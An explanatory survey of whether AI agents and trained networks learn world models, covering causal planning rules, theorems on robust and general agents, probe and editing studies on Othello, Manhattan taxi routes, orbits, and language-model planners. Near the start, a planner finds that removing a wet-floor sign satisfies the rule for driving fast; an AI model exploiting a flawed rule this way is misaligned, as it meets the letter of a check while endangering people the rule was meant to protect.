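A planning rule describes the effect of an intervention. The rule for driving through door 3 describes what happens if the robot drives through it, regardless of how often anyone has done so. In a structural causal model, each fact at the next moment is a function of the present facts and the action. Ordinary PDDL has no noise term, but the probabilities in PPDDL serve as one.

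The convention that unmentioned facts stay the same is also a causal claim. A rule for removing a sign would delete "sign in aisle 4" and not mention the floor, so the model correctly implies that the floor stays wet.

But people can write a correlation into the rules without noticing. An engineer might write a rule that the robot may drive fast only in aisles with no sign. That rule is sensible for a human driver, who wouldn't think of moving the sign. A planner searching for the quickest route could find the plan "remove the sign from aisle 4, then drive fast through aisle 4", and a validator would accept it. The precondition should have been that the floor is dry.

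### Adding a causal graph to a learned model

Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, tried to build causal structure into learned models. Their module, which they published in April, sits between the encoder and the predictor. It turns the latent state into a set of factors joined by arrows, with the strengths of the arrows in a matrix A. Training adds the penalty

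tr(exp(A ∘ A)) − k,

where k is the number of factors and A ∘ A is A with every entry squared. The penalty adds up the loops of every length, so it is zero only if there are none.

Ding and colleagues first train the encoder and predictor as usual. Then they freeze both and train the module, using the simulator's true state to tie the factors to real quantities such as positions. Finally, they retrain the predictor on the module's output.

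They added the module to eight world models in each of four simulated domains. For each test question, they changed something in the simulated state, such as the position of an object, and let the simulator work out what would happen next. The score is how often the model's prediction matched the correct result better than any other candidate. These are the averages over the eight models:

| Domain | Without module | With module | Models better / worse |
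|---|---|---|---|
| Three bodies under gravity | 12.4% | 23.7% | 7 / 0 |
| Chemistry | 25.0% | 28.3% | 5 / 3 |
| 2D shapes | 45.3% | 48.2% | 4 / 4 |
| 3D cubes | 25.8% | 26.9% | 5 / 3 |

Ding and colleagues emphasise the gravity result, where the eight models' scores rose by 102.5% on average. The best two models rose from about 11% to 41%, so they were still wrong more often than right. In the other domains the average gain was small, and in chemistry one model fell from 52.6% to 35.9%. Ordinary prediction also sometimes got much worse, with one chemistry model falling from 99.5% to 16.0% on single steps.

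It's also unclear how much the causal graph contributed. In a separate test on the gravity domain, one model's score rose from 11.5% to 31.0% after the full procedure. It still reached 27.7% without the causal module, so most of the gain seems to have come from other parts of the training. In the main comparison, the same model scored only 15.0% with the module, so the settings matter a lot. When Ding and colleagues left out the simulator's true states, which a real warehouse doesn't have, the model's accuracy on ordinary predictions fell from 91% to 9%.

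### What an agent needs to cope with change

Perhaps any sufficiently capable agent learns a causal model, so nobody has to build one in. For example, a robot that has learned to speed up wherever there is no wet-floor sign does well until somebody takes the signs away. To do well both before and after that change, it has to make choices that reflect the fact that removing a sign does not dry the floor.

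Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turned this intuition into a theorem. In their setting, an agent observes part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a score. A *shift* is an intervention on the environment, or a random mixture of several. The agent receives a description of the shift but can't practise under it. Its *regret* is how far its average score falls below the best possible average. They proved that if an agent has low regret under a wide enough range of shifts, its policy contains an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score.

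The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the robot has to choose between plain tyres and grip tyres before it enters an aisle it can't see. It scores 1 if the tyres suit the floor and 0 if they don't. The floor is wet with probability p, which the observer doesn't know. The observer announces a shift: somebody will flood the aisle with probability q, and otherwise leave it alone. The chance of a wet floor is now

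q + (1 − q)p,

and an optimal robot changes to grip tyres when this passes one half. The observer raises q gradually and sees the change at q = 0.444. Solving the equation gives p = 0.1.

The observer can then announce other shifts to find out what affects the floor. If the switching point stays the same after the announcement "somebody has removed all the signs", the robot's choices imply that signs have no effect on the floor. A change in the switching point after "somebody has mended the roof" implies that leaks affect it. The observer works backwards from the score to its causes, then to their causes, and in almost every environment can recover the complete causal graph and its probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the agent's regret, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also show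 the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

The proof sets two demanding conditions. The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and its decision must affect the score only directly, not by changing the environment. Diagnosing a patient meets the second condition, but carrying a crate doesn't. Richens and Everitt expected that the proof could work without the second condition. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), which also treats shifts as interventions, cites a later paper on tasks where the decision does change the environment.

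The blog post *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* raises two objections, one of which is that real agents don't receive a description of each shift and have to detect it through their senses. One of the theorem's authors replied, convincingly, that adapting without a description is strictly harder, so an agent that manages it must have learned at least as much.

The other objection is that the theorem is about the agent's behaviour, not what is inside it. The observer chooses the variables, and the procedure fills in the causal links between them. An observer who described the same warehouse with different variables would get a different model from the same robot. The post compares this to working out a utility function from a person's bets, which doesn't show that the person calculates utilities. This seems right, so "has learned a causal model" here means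 that the information can be recovered from the agent's decisions.

### What an agent needs to reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) varied the goals instead of the environment. A goal in their setting is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach door 3, then room B, then the loading bay", or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most d if its chance of reaching each goal is at least (1 − d) times the best possible chance.

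They proved that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

The theorem applies to any agent that meets the conditions, including one that nobody designed to have a world model. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to agents that can handle many long tasks.

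The estimate comes from giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose door 3 sticks, and the robot gets through on 70% of attempts. An observer who doesn't know this rate gives the robot the goal of trying door 3 ten times and either getting through at most r times or getting through more than r times. The robot must first commit to one of these outcomes, by turning left for "at most r" or right for "more than r".

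For r = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of more than six is 65%, so a good robot turns right. For r = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it turns left. The observer only needs to see the first turn. The switch from right to left at r = 7 shows that the median number of successes in ten attempts is seven, so P is about 0.7. More attempts give a finer estimate.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would also have to turn the correct way both times, because 35% is less than nine-tenths of 65%, and 38% is less than nine-tenths of 62%. It can choose wrongly only when the two chances are nearly equal, so estimates from imperfect agents are less precise but still useful.

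Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for trying the door and one for the result, and the first turn uses one more. A depth of 101 therefore allows 50 attempts. With n = 101 and d = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for a transition with P = 0.5. Greater depth can offset a high failure rate, so a robot with d = 0.9 would have the same error limit at a depth of 901.

The limit is much less useful for rare events. With P = 0.001 and the same n and d, it is about 0.0047, nearly five times P. The robot's choices might be consistent with an accident that never happens or one that happens once in 175 trips, when the true rate is one in 1,000. To bring the limit down to half of P, the robot would have to be equally reliable on goals with a depth of nearly 9,000. Richens and colleagues note that agents that handle only limited depth or sometimes fail don't have to learn rare transitions, so a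 robot could be very good at its work without learning how often a particular aisle floods.

The theorem also requires finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent must see the whole state and always choose the same action in the same circumstances. Every state must be reachable from every other, which excludes permanent damage, such as a robot driving off a loading bay and being unable to return. The theorem gives little or no assurance about rare or irreversible hazards, which include many of those an operator worries about most.

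The agent must also stay within the failure rate on every goal up to depth n, although the proof uses only n of them. Richens and colleagues tested agents that don't, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error of the extracted model still shrank roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

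Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that we shouldn't expect an agent to be good at everything. They proved that if an agent chooses actions using only the current state and goal, and isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which it fails more often than that. So they certify an agent one transition at a time. For n = 101 and d = 0.1, their limit on the error is 0.037 at P = 0.5, half the earlier limit. At P = 0.001 it is 0.0063, slightly higher than the earlier limit for the same P.

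In a maze with 625 cells, they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed their test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent consistently found a nearly optimal route to the key and then the door, but with the pen and paper it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. But the test needs the true probability of each transition, or a very good estimate. An operator who already has these numbers for the whole warehouse has less need to extract them from a robot. The test may be more useful for a few critical steps that engineers can measure separately.

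Even a perfect transition function may lack some causal knowledge. Suppose that every morning the robot finds some floors newly wet and some signs newly placed. A transition function can predict both correctly without specifying which caused the other. Richens and colleagues use an abstract example of this kind to show that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals. A robot could reach every goal in its own warehouse and still make mistakes if somebody removed the signs.

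### Short-sighted agents, random choices and hidden states

An agent that only plans one step ahead doesn't need a world model. If a robot's goal is to be in room B after its next action, it only has to know that door 3 is more likely to get it there than door 5. It would make the same choice if the doors worked 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

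The main theorem assumes that a robot's choices are fixed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends it to robots that sometimes choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. At one half the method stops working, because a robot could toss a coin to choose its first turn. It would pick the better option half the time, which is enough to meet the requirement, but nothing could be learned from its choices.

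The limit on the error is looser for random policies. At a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, it is about 0.12 for P = 0.5 and about 0.037, or 37 times P, for P = 0.001. Cifuentes also found that an agent with fixed choices needs to handle only much simpler goals than those in the original proof. Each goal is a choice between two sequences, such as "get through once" or "fail ten times in a row".

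The same paper extends the theorem to environments that the agent can't fully see. Even if every room looks identical to the robot, its policy must still contain the transition probabilities. This odd result holds because the goals refer to the real rooms and the robot has unlimited time. After the first turn, it can wander at random and will eventually make all its attempts at door 3 without knowing it. The robot needs knowledge only for the first turn, when it has to know which option is more likely.

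Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and points out that it depends on how the goals are defined. If the goals referred to what the robot observes, an optimal robot wouldn't need to know the hidden transitions. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. Real warehouse robots have deadlines and work from camera images, so this extension probably applies less directly to them than its title suggests.

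### From a model inside the agent to predictions about the agent

Suppose an observer extracts an accurate transition function from a warehouse robot. This function models the warehouse, so it predicts the probable result of each action but not which action the robot will choose. Two robots with the same model and different goals will do different things. Richens and colleagues also state that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan.

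If the observer also knows the goal and the failure rate, they can use the model to rule out some behaviour. Say the robot has to deliver a crate and must commit to one of three routes. The route through door 3 succeeds 95% of the time, the one through door 5 succeeds 93% of the time, and the one by the yard succeeds 60% of the time. A robot with a failure rate of at most 0.1 has to succeed at least 85.5% of the time, so it won't go by the yard. It could use either door, so the observer has bounded its behaviour but can't predict it, in the senses used earlier.

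That calculation works only in the environment where the observer learned the failure rate. Bellot and colleagues studied how much an observer can infer about an agent's decisions in a changed environment, under generous assumptions. The agent knows the exact effects of all its decisions in the original environment and always picks the best decision according to its own causal model. The observer has seen what each decision leads to in the original environment. They call the agent *weakly predictable* in the new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

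Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments. The first works for 40% of patients and the second for 60%. The hospital then wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. They describe two causal models that agree on everything anyone has observed. In one, the treatments would work for 20% and 80% of the new patients, so the system would choose the second. In the other, they would work for 80% and 40%, so it would choose the first. The observer can't tell which model the system has learned.

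They also worked out exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. In the simplest case, an observer can rule out the first treatment if

(share who had this blood pressure and did well on the second) > (share who had it and did well on the first) + (share who didn't have it).

The last term is there because nobody has seen how the other patients would respond at the new blood pressure. In the worst case for the second treatment, it would fail for all of them and the first would work for all of them. In the example, 40% of patients naturally had this blood pressure. The second treatment worked for all of these and the first for half, so the condition is 0.4 > 0.2 + 0.6, which is false. If 90% had naturally had it, with the same success rates, the condition would be 0.9 > 0.45 + 0.1, which is true, so the observer could be sure that the system wouldn't choose the first treatment. The observer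 can rule out more behaviour when the new environment is closer to what they have already seen.

Bellot and colleagues show that the observer can't rule out any decision if the system learns that something has changed but not how. The same is true if the system is pursuing some other goal whose relation to the observed one is unknown. They also proved that, even in the original environment, an observer can never tell from behaviour alone whether a system's own model counts its decisions as fair in one counterfactual sense. By that definition, a decision is fair if the outcome would have been equally good had the person belonged to a different group.

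This is consistent with the theorem about coping with change, which two of the same researchers proved, because in that theorem the observer sees the agent's decisions under a huge range of shifts. Here the observer has seen only one environment. Bellot and colleagues also show that data from several altered environments narrow the range of possible behaviour. For the warehouse, that would mean taking the signs away, flooding an aisle or locking a door, and recording what happens after each of the robot's possible actions.

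## Whether trained networks recover the rules of their domain

The theorems about capable agents describe what a network must have learned if it handles enough changes or goals. It's rarely clear whether a real network meets those conditions, so researchers also test networks directly, mostly in small worlds whose rules they know completely, such as board games, street maps, orbits and planning puzzles. A network trained on examples from such a world may have recovered its rules, or it may have learned shortcuts that give the right answer only on similar examples. The difference matters to an operator because shortcuts may fail in unfamiliar situations where the rules still apply.

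### Probes, edits and checks against the rules

Suppose a network learns to continue logs of the warehouse robot's work, such as "unlock door 3, drive to B, lift crate 12". The logs don't include a definition of a lock. As the network processes a log, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called *activations*.

A *probe* is a small separate classifier trained to predict a fact from these activations. Researchers record the activations for thousands of logs, label each log by whether door 3 was locked at that point, and train the probe on most of them. If the probe classifies the rest correctly, the activations contain the information. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations. A non-linear probe is itself a small network, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a probe may be computing the answer itself.

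A probe can also score high without detecting anything. If 80% of doors are unlocked, a probe that always answers "unlocked" is right 80% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares a probe's score with a floor, the score possible without the ability being tested. If the floor is 80%, a probe that scores 90% has recovered (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), or half, of the headroom between the floor and a perfect score.

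Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test that, researchers edit the activations by subtracting the pattern for "door 3 unlocked" and adding the pattern for "door 3 locked", then check whether the network stops predicting drives through door 3. This is an intervention in the causal-model sense, applied to the network instead of the warehouse.

Researchers can also check the network's output against the true rules without examining its internals. Of these tests, only this one measures what an operator would see, but its result depends heavily on which situations the researchers try.

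### A board game learned from lists of moves

The best-known experiments used Othello, a two-player game on a 64-square board. A player must place each disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A player needs to know the current colour of every disc to work out which moves are legal, and some discs change colour many times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network with about 25 million weights to predict the next move in Othello. It learned from 20 million games of random legal play, written only as lists of squares. They trained non-linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that the probes' error rate was 26.2% on a network with random weights and 1.7% on the trained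 one. When Li and colleagues edited the activations to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board.

Linear probes did badly, so the non-linear probes might have been computing the board state themselves instead of reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes failed. The network represents discs as "mine" or "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. A linear probe trained on those labels works, and simple additions to the activations change the predicted moves.

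*How High Is 0.6?* tested this result against a demanding baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. The linear probe was right on 99% of squares and closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy, so it must be reading the results of captures as well as which squares are occupied. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier studies indicate that the network first updates its representation of the board, then uses it to predict legal moves.

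This is good evidence that the network learned most of the game's rules, but it still breaks them occasionally. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the probability the network gives to illegal moves, which rises as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58, near the end. A program with the rules built in would give illegal moves zero probability throughout.

Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones. They then built a warning signal that needs no labelled examples, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it scores the illegal move higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their best refinement raised this to about 75%, which is still much too low to rely on.

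### Taxi rides through Manhattan

A network can make legal moves without any model of its domain. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

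The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training ride was a line of text with a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NE, E". Separate networks were trained on shortest routes, on shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and on random wandering. None of the networks received the map.

All three networks did very well by the usual measures. The most probable next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection in at least 91% of cases. Between 96% and 99% of complete routes were valid. The network trained on shortest routes produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

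Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks treated different routes to the same place as equivalent. Suppose one taxi goes north and then east, another goes east and then north, and both reach the same corner with the same destination. The same onward routes are open to both. The researchers had the network continue the first ride many times, then checked whether it gave every turn in those continuations a probability of at least 1% after the second ride. The *compression score* is the share of cases that pass. The best network scored 0.50, so in about half the cases it gave at least one of those turns a probability below 1%.

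They also tested detours. At each step, they had a fixed probability of replacing the network's turn with a random legal one, and they always left enough steps to reach the destination.

| Training rides | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of steps | Detours at 75% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes, altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
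| Random wandering | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

In the first row, detours at 1% of steps made about 30% of routes invalid. The shortest routes in the training data averaged nearly 40 turns, so only about a third of rides would include a detour at that rate. A single detour was therefore probably enough to invalidate most of the rides that had one. The network trained on random wandering was much more robust, although its share of valid routes fell to 0.51 when every detour took the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

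Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the best network's routes. Their method added a false street only when a route couldn't fit the real ones, but the map still had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors inserted at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map".

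Training data had a similar effect in Othello. The network trained on random games scored well on compression and played nearly perfect games despite detours. A second network, which Li and colleagues had trained on championship games, failed as soon as the detours began.

### A faithful map in the same network

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the internal activations of the network trained on random wandering. They averaged the activations over many visits to each intersection to get a typical pattern for that place, then located a taxi on a new ride by finding the closest pattern. This method was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

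They also changed the taxi's location in the network's internal representation. They chose two intersections that were each one turn from the same destination but required different turns. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted that intersection's pattern from the activations and added the second's. In 200 test cases, the network then chose the correct turn for the second intersection 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when they used the patterns of random intersections.

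The network's activations also encode the streets. Given the activations and a legal turn, a probe correctly predicted the next intersection in 89.2% of cases, at intersections that weren't in its training data. The network also has a pattern that represents the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*. When they removed this pattern, the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations.

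A network with a good map can still take streets that don't exist because its patterns for different intersections overlap. The patterns for about 4,500 intersections mostly occupy a space of 244 dimensions, and the average angle between a pattern and its nearest neighbour is 48°, which has a cosine of 0.67. If the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 100, the nearest neighbour's pattern registers at 67 even though the taxi isn't there. If the true signal drops to 50, the neighbour registers at about 33, and the gap between them shrinks from 33 to 17, so a smaller disturbance can make the wrong intersection look like the right one.

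Many of these mix-ups are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. If the network confuses two corners where a taxi can go only north or east, its next turn is still legal, and its record of earlier positions usually corrects the mistake.

The position signal is weakest when the taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination. Training rides started a median of 9 turns from the destination, whereas the test rides used to draw the strange map started 32 turns away. About 8.5% of these test rides included an illegal turn. In 6% of those cases, the network had given illegal turns a total probability below one in 1,000, and the random draw picked one. Nearly all the rest involved a weak position signal, interference from other intersections, or both. The illegal turns became much less likely when Beckmann and colleagues strengthened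 the signal or removed the interference.

They also explained the compression score. In all 146 pairs of rides they examined, the activations gave the correct corner at the end of both rides, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When they kept the rides the same and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

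The test is also very strict. It uses 30 continuations, each about 85 turns long for distant destinations. A pair fails if the network rejects even one of these roughly 2,500 turns. A network that rejected one turn in 2,500 at random would fail about 63% of pairs, so a score of 0.50 is compatible with a network that is consistent on the vast majority of turns.

### What the two taxi studies show

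Beckmann and colleagues have shown that the network trained on random wandering contains an accurate map and uses it to choose turns. The earlier conclusion about that network was wrong, or at least went beyond the evidence, because either a bad map or a good map that the network sometimes misreads could have produced the same behaviour.

The conclusion still looks right for the other two networks. Beckmann and colleagues applied their methods to those as well, and to two smaller networks trained on random wandering:

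| Network | Intersections decodable | Test rides with no illegal turn | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 71.7% | 0.10 |
| Shortest routes, altered lengths | 17.1% | 74.7% | 0.05 |
| Random wandering, large | 99.6% | 91.5% | 0.52 |
| Random wandering, small | 99.7% | 96.7% | 0.52 |
| Random wandering, small, extra training task | 99.9% | 97.3% | 0.56 |

The networks trained on shortest routes represent direction well enough to be useful, but they represent the street layout poorly. This makes sense because their training data contained no examples of a taxi leaving the best route.

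Vafa and colleagues' behavioural findings also stand. A network can contain an accurate map and still try to turn a taxi where there is no road. The large network gets its position wrong about three times as often as the small one trained in the ordinary way, although their maps are about equally good. To predict behaviour, an operator needs the network both to have a correct model and to use it reliably.

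A network with no map needs different training data, while one that has a map but loses track of its position might need only a stronger position signal. Beckmann and colleagues tried strengthening the signal by adding the correct position to the activations after every turn. The share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports their diagnosis, though nearly a third of pairs still failed the compression test. The method isn't a practical fix, because it needs a separate program to track the taxi's exact position.

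Changing the training is more practical. The extra task in the last row of the table comes from Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. An ordinary language model can look back at every earlier word, so nothing forces it to keep a compact summary of the present state. Their method also trains a small second network to predict the model's next internal state from its current one and the next word:

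next internal state ≈ g(current internal state, next word)

They proved that if the model learns both tasks perfectly, its internal state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future. Real training is imperfect, and in the taxi test the improvement over the same small network was modest. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) instead trains a network to predict several turns at once, and reports that it compresses better and handles detours more robustly on the same taxi data.

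### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Newton later explained those shapes with a law of force, which also applies to comets, tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns this law.

They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, using a small number of correct examples. If it had learned orbits by way of Newton's law, this should have been easy. The law says that

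F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The predicted forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for a formula that fit the predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. It found a different, nonsensical formula each time. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave the same program predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law all five times.

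The strange formulas are probably not laws that the network follows. A program that has to fit a formula to erratic numbers will always return one, and different samples will give different formulas. But the comparison shows that the network didn't apply the right law to the new task.

The same study tested Othello networks by giving each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and training the network further on 100 labelled games. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the standard type of network scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different ones apart. A network with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. But earlier training raised accuracy from 75% to 96% on a more natural task, saying which colour had more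 discs, so the networks had learned something useful about the board that the test with arbitrary labels didn't detect.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks tend to group positions by which moves are legal next. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, its boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in the taxi network, where it existed alongside an accurate map and made errors less harmful. So the grouping alone doesn't show that a network lacks a model of its domain.

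### Getting a network to represent forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed because of three design choices. The first was how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones. Even after training, the network captured only roughly which bins were close together, so it couldn't measure distance accurately enough to work out a force that depends on it.

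Liu and colleagues gave the network ordinary numbers instead of bins. At first this made its predictions worse, because small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this, since the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. It then predicted orbits better than the version with bins.

The network still didn't represent forces precisely. When it had 100 past positions, probes recovered the measurements of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but a probe for the force reached only about 0.9. In effect, the network fitted an ellipse to the past positions and extended it, as Kepler might have done. When Liu and colleagues limited it to the last two positions, the force probe reached 0.999 and the ellipse probes fell to about 0.9.

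Two positions are enough because of how Newton's law works. Over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

and the acceleration depends only on the force and the planet's mass. With no longer history to draw a curve through, the network has to work out something equivalent to the acceleration. This also makes the result a little less surprising. The formula can be turned round to give the acceleration from three successive positions, so a network that holds two positions and an accurate prediction of the third already has nearly everything a probe for the force needs.

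The network that drew ellipses made better predictions than the force-based network, because a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two points. Choosing between them by accuracy on familiar orbits would therefore favour the network that doesn't use forces. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training data, such as one where the path is no longer an ellipse.

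### Language models trained to plan

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, ran similar tests on a language model that writes plans. They trained Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, on two domains with explicit planning rules, Blocksworld, in which an arm stacks blocks, and a simplified version of parcel delivery by air. They compared three kinds of training plan: random sequences of legal actions, random sequences that never returned to an earlier state, and optimal or nearly optimal plans from a planner.

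On new problems of sizes seen in training, the models reached the goal about 99% of the time, whichever kind of plan they were trained on. Emami and colleagues then stopped each plan at a random step, listed every possible next action, and checked whether the model gave every legal action a higher probability than every illegal one. Models trained on random sequences did so in about 81% of cases, compared with 29% for those trained on random sequences without repeated states and 9% for those trained on optimal plans.

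The 9% is low even though the model almost never makes an illegal move, because the test penalizes it for giving almost no probability to legal but pointless actions. Those predictions are reasonable for a model trained on optimal plans, where such actions never come next. A linear probe could separate legal actions from illegal ones almost perfectly in all the models, so the models did encode the distinction. Probes for individual facts could always detect whether the arm was empty, but often not which block was on top of which.

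The models had trained on problems with three to five blocks. As a harder test, Emami and colleagues gave them problems with six to ten. The table gives the share of problems in which the model reached the goal.

| Training plans | 6 blocks | 7 blocks | 8 blocks | 9 blocks | 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, no repeated states | 53% | 28% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
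| Optimal plans | 59% | 31% | 14% | 6% | 6% |

The rules of stacking are the same for ten blocks as for five. The models that had been best at ranking legal actions never reached a goal, although more than half of their plans contained only legal actions. The results for optimal plans varied a lot between repeats of the same training, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points at six blocks, so engineers couldn't be sure what a single training run would produce.

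The probe for legal actions still worked well on the bigger problems, even in models whose probabilities no longer separated legal actions from illegal ones. Like the taxi network, these models contained correct information but behaved unreliably. The evidence is weaker than for the taxi network, though, because Emami and colleagues didn't edit the activations, so nobody knows whether these models use the information the probe detects.

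### Do larger models do better?

All these networks are small by current standards, and most of them learned a single subject from scratch. Both studies led by Vafa also briefly tested general-purpose models. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every three-seat seating puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about which further statements could be true matched in only 21% of cases.

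In the 2025 study, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 positions of a planet and the correct force for ten of them, but were not told that the numbers were forces. They had to predict the other 440 numbers, and mostly did so poorly. A physicist might have tried multiplying each known number by the squared distance from the sun, which gives the same result every time (about 0.0212 in the example Vafa and colleagues print). Newer models have replaced all three, so the results are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now.

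Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report more recent and much more impressive results in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They gave language models the complete planning rules and 360 new problems from eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks. The models had to write whole plans without tools, and a validator checked each plan. In a second version of the problems, random strings replaced all the names, so "drive" might become "xqv". The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, or to anything else that works purely from the rules.

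| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner tested | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The drop between the two columns shows how much a model depends on familiar words, and it is small for the best model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, so it might have been recalling methods it already knew. But its total fell by seven problems across those four domains and also by seven across the four it never recognised, which suggests that recognition wasn't the main reason for its success.

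The prompt contained the rules, so the test mostly measured whether these models could use them. They did this far better than the small networks, but unevenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in a domain about tightening nuts with spanners, but only 16 of 45 in one about planetary rovers, where the classical planner solved 31. A language model's plans are also not guaranteed to follow the rules, so Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through the validator before counting it.

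## How prediction errors grow over many steps

A model that predicts one step accurately can still be badly wrong after fifty steps, because in a rollout each prediction becomes the input for the next. Suppose the warehouse robot is pushing a crate down an aisle, and its model predicts the crate's position after each push to within 1 cm. The error after fifty pushes depends largely on how much the physics amplifies or shrinks small differences.

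Let L be the largest factor by which one step multiplies the difference between two nearby states. If the crate runs in a groove, each push brings it closer to the middle, so L is below 1. On a flat floor, a crate that starts 1 cm too far left stays 1 cm too far left, so L is 1. If the robot pushes from behind and nothing guides the crate, a slightly off-centre crate veers further off with every push, so L is above 1.

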